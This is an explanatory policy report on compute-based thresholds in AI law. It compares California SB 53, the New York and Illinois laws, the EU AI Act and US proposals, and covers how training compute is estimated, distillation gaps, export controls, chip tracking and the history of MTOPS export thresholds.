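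|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (placeholder) | Revoked in 2025 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequence models | Model covered | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Foundation model becomes a frontier model | Revenue above $500 million for most duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, many duties from 2028 | 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California |
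| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | 10^25 | Presumption that the developer can rebut; models below it can also qualify | None |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | 10^26 | Similar to California | Revenue above $50 million for any duties, $500 million for large developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, not passed | 10^26, adjustable by rule | Model becomes a frontier model | Large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

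### Four developers

Four invented companies show how the definitions work. Suppose it is 2028, all the enacted laws apply in full with their present wording, and each company offers one foundation model in the EU and all three states.

| Company | Training compute | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4×10^25 | $3 billion |
| Birch | 1.5×10^26 | $40 million |
| Cedar | 2×10^26 | $20 billion |
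| Dogwood | 10^24, by distilling Cedar's model | $3 billion |

**Alder** has no duties under the state laws. Its revenue is six times the threshold for a large frontier developer, but that test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. Alder is not one, because its model used less than half the required compute. If the model caused a serious incident, SB 53 would not require Alder to report it. In the EU, the model's compute is four times the threshold, so Alder must notify the Commission. Alder can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but that argument would fail if the model were among the world's best. It could be, because the Center for Data Innovation points out that more efficient training lets developers reach similar capabilities with much less compute.

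**Birch** is a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large one. It must publish the short transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an annual audit. Under the Great American AI Act draft, Birch would not be a frontier developer, because its revenue is below $50 million. It would also fall below the FRONTIER Act's large tier, however much it spent on AI. The EU's presumption applies to it in full, since Article 51 has no revenue test.

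If Birch's revenue rose to $600 million in 2028, it would become a large frontier developer at the start of 2029, without any change to its model.

**Cedar** meets every test and has all the state duties, including the Illinois audit. The EU presumes its model poses systemic risk. If Cedar also spent at least $10 billion on AI, it would be in the FRONTIER Act's very large tier and have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety practices.

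Even for a company with Cedar's status, these duties apply only to frontier models. SB 53 requires a framework for a company's "frontier models" and a transparency report when the company releases one. If Cedar also released a model trained with 8×10^25 operations, that model would need neither, even if it performed better than Cedar's frontier model.

**Dogwood** trained its model on the outputs of Cedar's model and matched that model's abilities with one two-hundredth of the compute, far below the states' threshold. SB 53 counts the compute used for later modifications along with that of the original training run, but only for modifications that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". Dogwood trained a separate model and did not modify Cedar's, so on the most natural reading Cedar's 2×10^26 operations do not count toward Dogwood's total.

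The EU can still regulate Dogwood's model as a systemic risk. According to Rijo, the Commission's guidelines count a model that produces text, images or video as general-purpose once its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, so a text model of this size would qualify. Dogwood's model is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities, but if Cedar's model is among the most advanced, a model that matches it has those capabilities by definition. The Commission could also designate Dogwood's model. Without the presumption, however, someone first has to find out how capable the model is.

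The New York State Senate bill, an earlier version of the state's law, would have covered Dogwood automatically. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one produced by distilling such a model. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the March 2026 amendments removed the cost requirement and the distillation rule. That rule would not have covered a model that reached the same ability through a better algorithm, because the rule depended on how the developer made the model.

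California's legislators knew that their definition could miss dangerous models. SB 53's findings state the aim of following the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Alder and Dogwood used less compute, but they do not quite fit either description, because both have substantial revenue and their models may be as capable as any other.

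### Unsettled questions about scope

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November 2026 study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should apply SB 53. The choices it lists as still open include which companies should be subject to such policies, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. According to the study, early decisions on these points are likely to affect how the state manages AI risk for years. Of its thirteen authors, led by Scott Singer, one now works at the California office that receives incident reports and another at Anthropic, an AI developer.

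The statute's threshold is a precise number, but its wording is still open to dispute. Suppose Cedar let anyone download its model's parameters, and Dogwood fine-tuned that model instead of distilling it. The fine-tuned model would appear to be a frontier model, because the compute total includes the original training run. Dogwood might still not be a frontier developer, since California and New York define one by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and Dogwood used very little. The version of the Illinois bill published as Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* instead refers to a person who trains a frontier model using compute that meets the threshold. That wording gives a regulator slightly more room to include Dogwood.

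SB 53 is also unclear about whether a partly trained model can count as a frontier model. A company that intends to exceed 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the start of the training run, but the statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. If the model caused harm halfway through the run, the company could argue that it did not yet have a frontier model and so had no incident to report. A regulator could reply that the law expressly covers developers who have only started training.

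## How is training compute counted, and does it track capability?

Developers usually estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of data it learned from. They also have to decide which calculations count as training, and the EU gives more detailed instructions on this than California does. Compute predicts capability fairly well among models of the same type and generation, but poorly across several years, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer calculations.

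### The standard estimate

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each training token, a model makes a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four. With P parameters and D training tokens, total compute C is therefore:

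C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula for large *dense* language models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and about a third of the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a real model of roughly this size, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

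Many newer models use a *mixture of experts* instead of a dense design. These models use only some of their parameters for each token, so P should include only those. If the 400-billion-parameter model used one eighth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 4.5×10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. The Commission gives no separate formula for such models, but its general method, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, leads to the same adjustment.

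Developers can also calculate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% of it, would need about 104 days to perform 3.6×10^25 FLOP.

The Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore estimate 9×10^24 for a model that actually used 1.1×10^25, which is over the threshold.

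### Which calculations count

The formula covers a single training run, but developers also spend compute on fine-tuning, on reinforcement learning (in which a model tries tasks and learns from scores) and on preparing data. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

Training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer that merges the parameters of several models must add up the compute used for each.

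The Commission does not count compute used for evaluations, for research that helps only through the lessons people learn from it, or for training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

SB 53, like the New York and Illinois laws, has a much shorter rule for counting training compute, which mentions only the original training run and the developer's later modifications.

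| Computation | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counted | Counted |
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the models that a developer merges | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
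| Training reward models | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations | Not counted | Not mentioned |

Suppose a developer spends 8×10^25 operations on the main run, 1.5×10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1×10^25 on generating private synthetic training data. By the Commission's method, the total is 1.05×10^26. If the developer leaves out the operations used to generate the data, the total is 9.5×10^25, and the model is not a frontier model in California. A regulator could argue that generating training data is part of training, but the statute does not settle the point.

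The treatment of distillation matters more because the amounts of compute are larger. A developer that trains a small model on a large model's outputs may have to count the compute used to produce those outputs, but not the compute used to train the large model. Producing text requires only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter for each token. A dense model with 400 billion parameters would use about 8×10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, or roughly 2% of the compute that trained it. The small model can acquire much of the large one's ability without the large model's training compute being added to its total.

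Under the EU rules, developers have to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts. If they expect it to cross 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks from then to notify the Commission, so the duty to notify can arise before the model exists. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep tracking the total, because the Commission counts a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model. For example, a model that starts at 9×10^24 FLOP can cross the threshold through a year of updates.

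### General-purpose models and modified models

The Commission also uses compute to identify general-purpose models, for which the AI Act has no numerical test. Its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. For this test, developers of models without systemic risk count only the compute that directly updates the parameters.

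An earlier draft suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure because several of the small models used for the draft were non-commercial research projects, which it did not consider representative. It then looked at eight models with about one billion parameters (the largest had 3.8 billion) that took between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 FLOP to train.

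The 10^23 FLOP figure is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds that figure but is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do well. A model below 10^23 FLOP can qualify in exceptional cases if it performs a wide range of tasks.

The Commission also uses compute to help decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the legal provider of a new one. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3.6×10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 1.2×10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute, so a fixed amount would have treated small and large models differently.

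Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the guidelines include a fallback. If the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

Under the fallback, a company that uses 5×10^24 FLOP to modify the 3.6×10^25 model becomes its provider if it has no way of finding out the original figure, but not if it knows it. It would then have to notify the European Commission and assess systemic risks, although its documentation would only have to cover the modification. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to meet the test and said it was mainly meant for the future.

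The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The Commission promised to review the guidelines as the technology changes and appears not to have issued a revision by early December 2026.

### How many models cross the thresholds

Outsiders can rarely apply these rules, because most leading developers do not publish their training compute. In mid-2025, Epoch AI placed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP but rated only nine of those estimates as high-precision. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that level.

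When a developer had released too little information, Epoch AI often estimated training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9×10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5×10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

The same test is evidence that compute tracks capability, because nobody could estimate a model's compute from its scores, even roughly, if the two were unrelated. But Epoch AI had to calibrate the method on models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because older models needed more compute to get the same scores. It did not use the method for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

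Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP. The projection depends heavily on how much companies spend on their largest computing clusters.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
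| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

These figures count each large training run once, however many versions a company builds from it. They also leave out models that are neither influential nor near the state of the art, so a law could cover more models than the figures include. Using a different method, Kumar and Manning forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. In their forecast, the number of models above the threshold stays roughly stable only if the threshold moves with the largest model's training compute.

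### Efficiency changes what a threshold measures

A fixed compute threshold also corresponds to more capable models each year, because algorithms become more efficient. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. They put the results of many benchmarks on one scale, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks.

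At that rate, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take about 1.7×10^25 a year later, and would fall below 10^25 after about 15 months. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, so by December 2026 a developer would have needed about an eighth as much compute to match a model that was at the threshold when the law passed. The figure for any particular dangerous skill could be well above or below that, because the rate is an average over many benchmarks.

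As training becomes more efficient, a legislator who wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should lower the threshold by a factor of about six each year. One who wants to cover only the leading models should raise it as growth in spending makes the largest training runs larger, which grow by a factor of 4.6 a year in Epoch AI's median scenario. Starting from 10^26, the first threshold would be about 2.8×10^24 after two years and the second about 2.1×10^27, some 760 times higher.

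Much of the argument over whether the 10^26 threshold is too high or too low comes from a difference in aims. The Center for Data Innovation wants the category to stay small and worries that hundreds of models may soon exceed the threshold, while Anthropic worries about capable models that fall below it.

### Anthropic's figures

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in ability than additional compute, although compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

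Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. IT之家 reports that he wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the figures, and a reputation for efficiency is good for its business. But Anthropic used them to argue for a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them hurts the company competitively.

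The disclosure's implications for the state laws depend partly on what Anthropic counted. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported McCandlish's clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts. It is less clear whether they include synthetic data. That could matter for a model just below the threshold, but Kaplan wrote that many models had used considerably less compute, and a different counting method would probably make no difference for those.

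California's duties for frontier models, including incident reporting, don't apply to a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations, and the same will be true in New York and Illinois when their laws take effect. If Anthropic has trained at least one model above the threshold, it is a large frontier developer, because its revenue is far above $500 million. In the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, exceed 10^26 and that several of the Opus models do not. If he is right, California regulates Anthropic as a large frontier developer, but its duties for frontier models don't apply to many of the models Anthropic's customers use.

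The EU leaves a smaller gap than the state laws do. It presumes that any Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations poses systemic risk, and it can still classify a model below 10^25 that way if the model matches the most advanced ones. The two proposals in the US Congress would start with the same gap as the state laws.

The figures also suggest that fewer models may cross the 10^26 threshold in 2027 than Epoch AI projected, if other leading companies have become as efficient as Anthropic. But Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its models may not be typical.

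### Compute spent on answering

Neither the EU nor the states count the compute a model uses after training, when it answers questions or carries out tasks. Reasoning models improve their results by using more of this compute, which has weakened the link between training compute and capability.

The dense 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8×10^11 operations for each token it writes. A 1,000-token answer takes about 8×10^14 operations, and a million tokens of reasoning take about 8×10^17, a thousand times as many. The longer attempt may solve problems that the shorter one cannot. It still uses only about one 45-millionth of the model's training compute, so a user can greatly increase the compute applied to a problem without approaching the scale of a training run.

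Tillman (2026) distinguishes two versions of this effect in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. In one, a model improves with extra compute only up to the largest amount it used on a single task during training. In the other, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation", it keeps improving beyond that amount. Tillman considers the second version more recent and thinks it makes testing for dangerous abilities much harder, since evaluators may use less compute on each task than a determined user would. This difficulty therefore also affects the capability tests that many critics would use instead of a compute threshold.

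### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute as a first filter, call it an imperfect proxy for risk and argue that regulators should not use it alone to choose precautions. The European Commission also calls it an imperfect proxy for generality and capability, but considers it the most suitable criterion for now. The Commission is looking for alternatives that small companies could apply easily.

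The case for compute is mainly practical. When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a law will cover them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is fairly simple, and developers can generally tell in advance whether they will cross it. Outsiders have more difficulty verifying compute while companies keep their figures secret, although an auditor with access to a company's records could check how many chips it used and for how long. A capability test is harder to apply before training, and its result depends on which tasks the evaluators choose and how much compute they allow for each.

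A compute threshold used as a first filter can cover too many models, as long as a second check exempts the harmless ones. Missing a dangerous model is more serious because that model never reaches the second check. Anthropic's figures are therefore a stronger objection to a threshold of 10^26 operations than the prospect of hundreds of models qualifying, which would mostly mean more work for regulators and developers.

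The filter argument fits the EU's rules better than the American ones. The EU lets developers rebut the presumption and lets the Commission designate models that fall below the threshold. The state laws provide neither option, so they cover weak models trained with more than 10^26 operations and miss capable ones trained with fewer.

Lowering the state threshold to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic recommends, would cover many models that the laws now exclude. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, within about 15 months developers could match models that now take 10^26 operations to train while staying below the new threshold.

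## What does compute governance include?

Compute governance means monitoring or controlling AI development through chips, data centres and computing power. The phrase covers several policies, from export controls on chips to free supercomputer time for universities, and people who argue about it often have different policies in mind.

The usual reference is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a paper by 19 authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. It starts from the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone with data or an algorithm can copy it almost for free, whereas chips are physical goods that few companies can make. Governments can therefore control compute in ways that would not work for data or algorithms.

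Even summaries of this paper differ in emphasis. One, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, comes from GovAI, a research centre where several of the paper's authors worked. It lists tracking compute, subsidising or limiting access to it, and building "guardrails" into hardware. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary, *What role can compute play in AI governance*, uses the training thresholds in US and EU rules as its examples.

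A law can also use training compute only to decide which models it covers, as California's SB 53 does. Its duties, such as publishing a safety framework, do not involve chips. Sastry and colleagues distinguish such a threshold from rules that act on hardware, but they also list the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order as an example of compute governance.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

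Sastry's team names four properties that make compute governable:

- **Detectable.** Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, housed in a data centre with a large power supply and cooling system. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts. Satellite images can show the building but not what its computers are doing, and a government could hide one underground.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. Algorithms are much harder to withhold, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.
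- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Nobody has an equally good measure of a research team's talent.
- **Made by a concentrated supply chain.** In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

The market shares are several years old, and the team warned that the supply chain could become less concentrated.

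*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that most compute governance concerns the development of models rather than their use. A large training run is much harder to hide than a copy of a finished model, which needs relatively few chips to run. Regulators would therefore struggle to find every copy, especially after a theft or leak.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Governments can use compute for three functions. *Visibility* means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. *Allocation* means changing who gets computing power and for which projects. *Enforcement* means preventing or responding to rule violations. A single policy can serve several functions. For example, refusing to sell chips to a company that broke the rules changes allocation and also enforces the rules.

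Some of the mechanisms in the paper, such as subsidies and reporting duties, are familiar, but others would be new. An international registry would record each transfer of an advanced chip. A "compute reserve" would buy most of the world's leading chips and release them at a chosen pace, somewhat as a central bank manages the money supply. Chips could also stop working when a digital licence expired, or start a large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically.

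Not all of the authors support these ideas, and they call enforcement through hardware highly speculative. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still found that the main policies invoking hardware controls assumed the controls were technically feasible without showing that they were.

### Three measures of computing power

Rules about compute use three quantities that are easy to confuse:

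- **Total operations** measure how much calculation a training run took. The state laws' threshold of 10^26 is a total.
- **Operations per second** measure the speed of a chip or cluster. An H100 can perform up to about 990 trillion (9.9×10^14) operations per second on 16-bit numbers.
- **Total processing performance (TPP)** is the rating in US export rules. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For the H100 this gives 990 × 16 = 15,840.

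TPP includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that doubles its speed when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers keeps the same TPP. Like operations per second, TPP measures how fast hardware can work, so neither figure can be compared with a training total without a running time.

Biden's executive order used both a total and a speed. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. To find how long such a cluster needs for such a model, divide the total by the speed the cluster actually achieves:

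time = total operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a cluster reaches in practice. At 30%, the figure Sastry's team uses in a cost estimate, the calculation is:

10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days

A cluster of that speed would need about 101,000 H100s.

The latest US export rule applies to far smaller clusters than the executive order does. Its threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. A cluster at the executive order's threshold would have more than 130 times as much computing power. At 16 bits and 30% utilisation, 760 H100s would take about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations.

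### Six policies under one name

| Policy | What officials measure | Who has duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of training runs | Total operations | Model developers | In force in the EU; US federal duty ended in January 2025 |
| Export controls | TPP and memory bandwidth | Chip exporters and resellers | In force; extended in November 2026 |
| Customer checks | Customers' ownership and the TPP available to them | Data centres, foreign chip foundries and exporters | In force under the November export rule |
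| Location verification | Where each chip is | Chip makers and exporters | In a bill before Congress |
| Public computing | Computing capacity and time | Governments that fund it | US, UK and EU programmes under way by 2024 |
| Caps agreed between states | Where chips are and what they are doing | Governments | No agreement |

Compute governance includes reporting rules. EU developers must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 FLOP. The American states also use a compute threshold, but they ask for safety information rather than a count of operations.

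**Export controls.** The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, relaxed them somewhat in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review licence applications case by case for chips below 21,000 total processing performance (TPP) and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. One condition limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States.

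In November BIS extended the controls to remote access. A Chinese company that could not import a chip might still rent one in a third country, and BIS (2026) said it wanted the rules on remote access to match those on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies across linked data centres and to companies from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

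The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. It formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

**Customer checks.** Biden's order was meant to make cloud providers identify foreign customers who bought enough compute to train a model with 10^26 operations. The November rule instead makes data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters investigate whether companies or people in the restricted countries own or control their customers, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. Both policies are called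 "know your customer", but the newer one depends on ownership and hardware capacity rather than the size of a training job.

**Location verification.** The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Possible methods include site inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip. In a signal-based check, a server at a known location contacts the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

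The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

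Inspections could be weaker than signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the act a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced. A smuggler who knows the date can move chips back for the visit. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 8 December that the House's annual defence bill includes the act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

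**Public computing.** The US National AI Research Resource, Britain's AI Research Resource and the EU's EuroHPC programme fund computing capacity for users outside the big technology companies. They expand access to compute without placing new limits on private developers.

Compute governance could include agreements between countries not to train models above a certain size, but each country would need evidence that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments could rule out secret, dangerous development if they accounted for nearly all AI chips and verified that those chips were being used for something else, since knowing the chips' locations would not be enough.

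### Objections and replies

Sastry's team discusses the dangers of its own proposals at length, including **concentration of power**. An official who can switch off chips remotely has power over a resource that much of the economy needs. Companies might capture the regulator, an authoritarian government might use the switch against its opponents, and hackers might gain control of it. The team recommends narrow legal powers, judicial review and an exemption for small-scale computing. These safeguards help only where governments obey their own courts. Concentration of power is a strong objection to remote switches and a compute reserve, but a much weaker one to reporting. Public computing can spread power more widely.

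Monitoring also threatens **privacy**. The team replies that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so regulators could leave consumer devices alone. Cloud providers already record each customer's chip-hours for billing. This reply works well for individuals but less well for AI companies, because a government file on every large training run would be valuable to spies and competitors.

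Compute becomes a weaker means of control each year as training becomes more efficient. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, an ability that would take the 760-chip cluster 14 years to train today would take it less than five months to train two years from now. Better methods for splitting training across several sites would also make large runs harder to detect.

Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so governments can keep watching the few companies that build them. They also suggest using these companies' lead to develop defences before dangerous abilities spread. This works if the main concern is the newest models, but it cannot permanently stop a given dangerous ability from spreading. It also does not help with specialised models such as AlphaFold 2, a protein model that took fewer than 10^23 operations to train.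 Sastry and colleagues accept that such models need other kinds of regulation.

**Smuggling** is a problem for export controls in particular. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers. Supporters of location verification hope to catch more of this trade. But verification would not reveal a Chinese company renting a chip that stayed in Malaysia, so customer checks matter too.

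Export controls can also encourage China to build a supply chain that the United States cannot influence. Defenders of the controls point out that China was pursuing independence long before October 2022, but this does not show whether the controls sped up the effort.

### When people argue about different proposals

Suppose a scientist tells a parliamentary committee that she supports compute governance, meaning that developers should report large training runs. A chip company's representative takes her to mean export controls and objects that lost sales would help Chinese competitors. He may be right about export controls, but a reporting duty would not stop his company from selling chips.

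The scientist replies that the rule would affect only a handful of companies. That may be true of reporting above 10^26 operations, but it is false of the November export rule, which can affect a data centre with fewer than a thousand chips. The committee could therefore reject "compute governance" because of the trade argument without having considered her proposal, or accept it because few companies would have to report without having approved export controls.

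The confusion can also hide a real disagreement. The scientist and the representative might both endorse "monitoring compute", even though she wants regulators to see the total compute used in each training run and he would accept only a count of exported chips. A chip count cannot show whether a buyer trained one large model, trained many small ones or used the chips to answer customers' questions. The committee would have to ask what each of them wants to measure, who would have to report it and what would happen if it passed a set limit to find out whether they agree.

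## Who can change a legal definition, and how fast?

The United States used a fixed threshold to regulate computing power long before anyone wrote an AI law. In 1992 the Commerce Department defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export anything faster, because such machines could help a foreign government design nuclear weapons. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold.

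The government tried to keep up by raising the licensing threshold. The table shows the speed above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to a civilian buyer in countries such as China and Russia.

| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
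| January 2002 | 190,000 |

LawAI counts six updates within a decade. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, counts seven from 1993 to January 2002.

By then the unit itself was obsolete. Buyers could link many slower computers, none of which needed a licence, into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the threshold was 28,000. Experts in government and industry agreed that even a threshold of 70,000 would not have solved the problem, because MTOPS did not account for clusters or new processor designs. Officials raised the threshold twice in 2000 but were much slower to change the unit. A study for the Commerce and Defense departments had called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995, but the government replaced it only in February 2006, with a unit called weighted teraflops, according to GAO's *President's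 Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

Congress was partly responsible for the delay. A defence act for 1998 used MTOPS in its reporting requirements and required the President to justify each increase in the threshold. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls for lack of a meaningful standard, but he kept them because the act required them. The House voted down a repeal in 2003.

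The justifications were often weak. When the threshold rose to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, the White House told Congress that ten named companies would soon be selling servers that fast. GAO contacted the companies and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Commerce officials had not formally studied what foreign companies sold, because the computer industry had already made its case informally.

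This history is good evidence that a fixed number goes out of date and that a bad metric can outlast many revisions of the number, but weaker evidence about which way an AI threshold should move. MTOPS measured the speed of a machine for sale. As ordinary computers got faster, the definition covered more and more harmless ones, so raising the number was the obvious response. Raising an AI training threshold would not be enough, because such a threshold can be too high and too low at once. Distillation, however, closely parallels clustering, since both let people obtain a restricted level of performance without crossing the threshold.

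### Four ways to update a definition

A legislature writes a *statutory definition* into a law, and an agency writes a *regulatory definition* under powers the legislature gave it. Many laws use both, with a general description in the statute and the details in a regulation.

| Method | Who decides | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| New statute | Legislature | Any part of the definition |
| US federal agency rule | Agency, after public comment | Whatever the statute lets the agency define |
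| EU delegated act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The thresholds in Article 51, with added benchmarks |
| California's annual review | Legislature, on a department's advice | Any part, but only by a new statute |

**New statutes** have no standard timetable. New York replaced the RAISE Act's definitions about three months after the governor signed it, but legislators had California's text to copy. Passing a statute generally takes more effort than issuing a regulation, and a bill can fail at more points.

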